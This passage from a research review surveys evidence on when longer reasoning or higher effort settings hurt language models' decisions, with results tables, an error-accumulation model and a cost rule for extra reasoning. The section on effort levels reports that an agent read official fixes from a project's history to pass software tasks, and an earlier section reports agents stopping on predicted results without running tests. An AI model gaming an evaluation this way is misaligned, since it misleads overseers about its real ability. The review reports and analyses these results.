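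None of these truncation and editing experiments used gambles with stated odds, where the calculation is short and easy to alter. Researchers could let a model work out the value of a 70% chance of $100, then change the 70% to 50% in its written reasoning and remove any stated preference. If the model then took a sure $60, its choice would depend on the calculation. If it still gambled, it might have ignored the calculation or noticed that the number no longer matched the question, so researchers would need to check whether it corrected the error. The same experiment would help explain Ge and colleagues' finding that asking for an explanation changed models' choices between gambles, if the models wrote their explanations before choosing.

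## When longer reasoning makes decisions worse

Written reasoning can turn a model's good decision into a bad one. Earlier sections described reasoning that made models overconfident or made them follow an emotional prompt more closely. Researchers have found several other ways reasoning can do harm, which they usually call overthinking. They use the word both when a model decides worse because it reasoned for longer and when it reaches the same decision using more computation.

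### Patterns that are hard to put into words

People sometimes make worse judgements when they put their thoughts into words. In a 1990 experiment, people who had described a face were worse at recognising it afterwards. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used six findings of this kind to predict where a chain of thought would hurt language models' performance. They expected harm in the three tasks where people's difficulty came from language, but not in the other three, where it came from something else, such as limited memory.

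In the first task, a model received 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. Invalid strings differed from valid ones by a single letter. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first, while guessing would score 50%. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of most other models by 2 to 9 percentage points, but it did not lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In the second task, all six models that could read images got worse at matching faces when they reasoned, although for one model the drop could be due to chance.

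The third task shows most clearly how reasoning hurt performance. A model had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, going through the list up to 15 times with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group about 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so a model could memorise the answer for each colour. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get the whole list right when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight right answers out of ten, the score it would get by relying only on the 80% feature.

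The parallel with people broke down in the other three tasks, one of which is close to a practical decision. In the human version, people saw 48 statements about four apartments for only four seconds each. They chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. People had to deliberate from memory, but a model can reread every statement. Liu and colleagues described each apartment with 80 statements and had GPT-4o rate how each one would affect an average tenant. The best apartment was the one with the highest average rating. This is how often the models chose it, first directly and then with reasoning:

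| Lead over the next best apartment | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35% → 50% | 50% → 62% | 47% → 45% | 42% → 6% |
| Medium | 57% → 58% | 62% → 72% | 57% → 56% | 44% → 5% |
| Large | 72% → 84% | 81% → 95% | 80% → 87% | 43% → 20% |

Llama often failed to give any answer after reasoning, which explains its sharp drop in performance. Reasoning mostly helped the Claude models, probably because the task mainly requires adding up many small advantages. Results on the last two tasks, spotting contradictions and judging the water level in tilted cups, varied by model. Liu and colleagues reported no harm from reasoning in these three tasks in the first version of their paper, but described the effects as mixed in the 2025 version.

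Human psychology seems to be a good guide to where reasoning fails. In a conference poster, Liu and colleagues compare their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct and reasoned answers, and report more and larger losses from reasoning in their own. But they chose tasks because reasoning might fail on them, so their results can't show how often it hurts in ordinary use. Their experiments also compared reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't show what happens as the reasoning gets longer.

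### Dropping a sensible first guess

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of models' reasoning. The models predicted the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study time had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, and the other facts were much less useful. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study time. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions followed sleep and stress more, and its errors increased. A model can reason plausibly about how tiredness affects a student's grades without having any evidence of the size of the effect.

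The effect varied by model. With longer reasoning, errors also clearly grew for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, but they shrank for Qwen3-32B and showed no clear trend for Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini or o3. When the researchers added 8 or 16 other students with their grades to the prompt, every model became more accurate, and the length of reasoning stopped mattering for all except o3-mini. The harm therefore came mostly from having to guess which facts were important. A company that wants a model to predict which customers will pay late could avoid much of this harm by including examples of past customers and whether they paid on time.

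Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. In another test, Gema and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 that someone had an apple and an orange, added some unrelated probabilities, and asked how many fruits the person had. The model was right almost every time without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The researchers built these tasks to look for such a decline, and found none on standard arithmetic tests.

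Newer models still do worse on some questions with thinking turned on. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 trick questions, many of them similar to the car-wash question in the previous section. Thinking raised each model's overall accuracy by about 3 points. But GPT-5.4's accuracy fell 26.7 points on questions about simple physics, and Claude's fell 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a phrase. Each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs of each question but gives a total of 300 responses per model, which implies three runs. If there were three, GPT-5.4's largest drop was four answers out of 15. Accuracy rose in some categories by as much as it fell in others, so much of this variation could be chance.

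### Long answers and wrong answers

A long chain of thought can result from a model's difficulty with a question rather than cause it. Gema and colleagues studied reasoning length both by setting the budget themselves and by letting the model choose, in which case they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. When the model chose and the questions contained five distracting details, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. There was no such fall when the researchers set the budget.

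Ranking answers to the same question rules out the explanation that harder questions get longer answers. But a model whose reasoning has gone wrong probably writes more while trying to fix it, so the error could be causing the extra length. The same problem affects *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), which reports that the shortest of several answers to a mathematics question was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average. The longest was clearly worse than a random one. This is a good reason to pick the shorter of two answers a model has already written, but it doesn't show that cutting the longer one short would have improved it.

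Limiting the reasoning sometimes helps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what other people believe or intend. On these questions too, long reasoning was associated with failure, and capping thinking tokens reduced the problem.

### Planning instead of looking

An agent can often settle a question by trying something and observing the result. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, examined 4,018 attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems, and describe three ways in which agents neglected to do this:

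- The agent kept planning and hardly acted.
- It issued several actions at once, each depending on the one before, without waiting to see whether the first had worked.
- It stopped because it had predicted the result, without running a test.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each attempt from 0 to 10 for this behaviour, without being told whether the fix had worked. Attempts with higher ratings succeeded less often, and reasoning models' ratings were almost three times as high as those of other models.

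These ratings measure a model's failure to look, not how much it reasons. OpenAI's o1 hides its reasoning, so its ratings had to rely on its actions. It solved 29.1% of the problems at high effort and 21.0% at low effort, so more reasoning helped overall, but the whole test cost $1,400 at high effort and $400 at low effort. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower rating solved 27.3% of the problems for $800, and choosing among three attempts solved 30.3%. The ratings are useful for choosing between attempts, even if they don't show that long reasoning caused the failures.

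*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples in which turning thinking on changed an agent's actions for the worse. In one, the agent wrongly reasoned that it couldn't reach an online document and gave up without searching. In another, it made a mistake doing a calculation in its reasoning, while the same agent without thinking ran code and got the right answer. These cases were selected to illustrate failures. Li, Yue and colleagues, however, found that Qwen3-235B was much more likely to use the tools it needed when it was thinking.

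### An error at every step

In many tests, accuracy rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports this pattern across a variety of models and logical tasks. The usual explanation is that splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to make a mistake.

Suppose a model splits a problem into n equal steps. Each step has a probability of 0.8/n² of failing because it is too hard, and a further 1% chance of a slip, such as copying a number wrongly. The answer is right only if every step is right, so the probability of a right answer is (1 − 0.8/n² − 0.01)ⁿ.

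| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 19% | 62% | 78% | 83% | 81% | 71% | 52% |

The first few steps help a lot because they break up the hard part of the problem. After about nine steps, further splitting barely reduces the difficulty, and errors accumulate. Accuracy would peak after more steps on a harder problem, and after fewer steps with a more capable model. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports both patterns in experiments on mathematics problems, and *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives the pattern for more capable models from a theory of how reasoning divides up a task.

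The calculation assumes that the model never notices its mistakes. If it checks its work and corrects them, extra steps can remove errors as well as add them, and the curve may keep rising or level off. GPT-5.5's news forecasts, for example, improved and then levelled off as effort increased.

The chance of a mistake at each step might also grow as the chain gets longer, because the model has to find the current state of the problem in more text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this on puzzles in which a model must keep track of an exact arrangement through a series of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. If the risk per move were constant, it would have solved about 47% of the 30-move puzzles (0.78³). It solved fewer, which is consistent with a growing risk.

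However, the researchers varied how many moves a puzzle needed, not how much the model wrote about the same puzzle. A puzzle that needs 30 moves can't be solved in ten, so these results don't show that shorter reasoning would have worked better. The researchers also limit their claim to tasks that require exact tracking, which excludes approximate and probabilistic reasoning. The claim could still apply to exact steps within a decision, such as counting a list of 100 past payoffs. For that kind of work, they recommend letting the model run a program. On one set of puzzles, models with tools solved 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone.

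### Not knowing which cues to trust

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) proposes a different explanation, that reasoning does harm when a model can't tell which of its cues are reliable. A doctor who knows how accurate each test is should use all the results, but someone guessing whether two countries will sign a treaty might think of ten relevant considerations without knowing which of them predict anything.

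Bogdan proves that, under certain assumptions, the best policy in such cases is to use a few of the most reliable cues and then stop. Under stronger assumptions, this policy becomes a rule of thumb that psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls "take the best". To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, a person might first ask whether either has a major airport. If only one does, the person picks that city and ignores everything else.

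Bogdan's central result is theoretical, and it depends on what the chooser is trying to achieve. The ideal chooser minimises expected free energy, which includes a penalty for the chooser becoming too committed to a view of its own reliability. A chooser that only wants the highest expected payoff has no such penalty, so it can give a doubtful cue little weight and lose only the time spent considering it. Extra cues harm that chooser only if it weighs them wrongly, which real models may well do.

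Bogdan tested one prediction of the theory, that longer reasoning would lower accuracy on questions where the quality of the evidence is unclear. The experiment used 45 questions and seven models: two frontier systems and five open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question five times at each of five reasoning lengths, from none to unlimited. Bogdan preregistered the prediction and the standard for success.

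Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by an estimated 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). It did not have this effect on the comparison questions, which had definite answers. The effect was clear in the larger open models, but the evidence was weaker for the two frontier systems. The two weakest models showed no effect or the opposite effect.

The result supports the prediction more than the explanation, because the uncertain questions differed from questions with definite answers in many ways. They included forecasts of one-off events, invented scenarios, dilemmas and contests against an opponent. For a dilemma such as which of two patients should get the only ventilator, accuracy also depends on what the researcher counts as a good answer. A more direct test would keep the question the same and change only the information the model is given about how reliable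 its cues are.

### Little harm on easy questions

If longer reasoning regularly turned correct answers into wrong ones, it should lower scores on questions that models already get right. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimetres long a metre-long rod is. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers kept these only if another copy of that model answered correctly all eight times it was asked. The benchmark also included hard puzzles and competition problems.

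| Model | Easy questions, thinking off | Easy questions, thinking on | Hard questions, thinking off | Hard questions, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 32.1% | 58.3% |

Thinking slightly improved all four models' accuracy on the easy questions. When Aggarwal and colleagues broke down the Qwen3 results by answer type, they found "limited evidence" of significant harm. But the Qwen3 models used more thinking tokens than they needed, around 1,500 per easy question. Asking them not to overthink cut this by 23% without lowering accuracy.

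The gains on hard questions are probably larger than a user would normally see, because the researchers chose most of those tasks for showing a large benefit from thinking. The easy questions are a fairer test of harm, since models that start above 95% have plenty of room to get worse. These questions contained no misleading features, hidden patterns or uncertain outcomes, so they show that length alone does little damage. The losses in the earlier experiments therefore probably depended on something in the task that could mislead the model.

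### When another step is worth taking

Whether to keep reasoning is also a decision under uncertainty. Another step is worth taking only if its expected gain outweighs the added expense and delay. If a right choice is worth V more than a wrong one, and the step raises the chance of choosing correctly by d, the expected gain is d × V. This gain is zero when the step can't change the choice, even if the step looks sensible.

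Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, calculate the cost of delay. They divide the number of tokens the model writes by its speed to get the waiting time, then multiply by the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. Suppose a round of reasoning takes 6,000 tokens, the model writes 50 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost $10. The round costs 6 cents in computing and takes two minutes, which adds $1.12 if somebody is waiting, for a total of $1.18.

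Now suppose the model is choosing between a sure $60 and a 70% chance of $100. The right choice is worth $10 more on average. With some invented figures for how much each round helps, the rule gives:

| Round | Chance of the right choice | Expected gain | Worth it if someone is waiting? | Worth it if nobody is waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% → 80% | $2.00 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 80% → 90% | $1.00 | no | yes |
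| 3 | 90% → 92% | $0.20 | no | yes |
| 4 | 92% → 91% | −$0.10 | no | no |

The model should stop after one round if someone is waiting and after three if nobody is. If the stakes were 100 times higher, the third round would gain $20 and be worthwhile either way. The fourth round makes the decision worse, so it would be a mistake even if it were free.

A model that judges each round of reasoning separately can stop too early. Half of a calculation may be useless until the other half is done, so two rounds together can be worth the computation even when the first alone gains nothing. The harder problem is that models can't know the gains in advance and are poor at guessing them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the length of a reasoning chain often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, not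 how much computation it needs. Aggarwal and colleagues found that each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened models' reasoning by 42 tokens.

### What higher effort buys

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues measured what users gain for the money they spend on higher effort settings. They ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on mathematics, science questions and two sets of computing tasks for agents. The models are recent but not the strongest of late 2026, and the tasks have definite right answers.

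Models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On one of the agent tests, raising GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "xhigh" effort gained five tasks and lost eight, reducing its total from 76 of 89 to 73. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting, so a model could lose a task by chance. When they examined four runs per task on another test, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The losses are therefore weak evidence that extra effort makes a model's work worse.

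The evidence that longer reasoning wastes money is much stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of software problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it took about twice as many turns. Switching reasoning off didn't always save money. GPT-5.6 Luna made four times as many calls with reasoning off as at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

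Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from looking up the answers. In the original software test, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Models that chose their own effort level from a task's description did not consistently do better than random choice. It was simpler and more effective to start at the lowest setting and move to the highest only if an outside check showed that the first attempt had failed. On the test where GPT-5.6 Sol had lost eight tasks, this raised its success rate from 83.0% at the highest setting to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Part of the improvement comes from the second attempt, which the fixed setting didn't get, so a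 fairer comparison would allow two attempts in both cases.

This method suits software, where a test can show that a fix doesn't work. It is much harder to use for gambles, diagnoses or forecasts, because a single bad outcome doesn't show that the choice was bad. To set the effort level for such decisions, someone would have to run a model at several settings on many past cases, compare the average payoffs, and pay for more reasoning only where the gain covers its cost.
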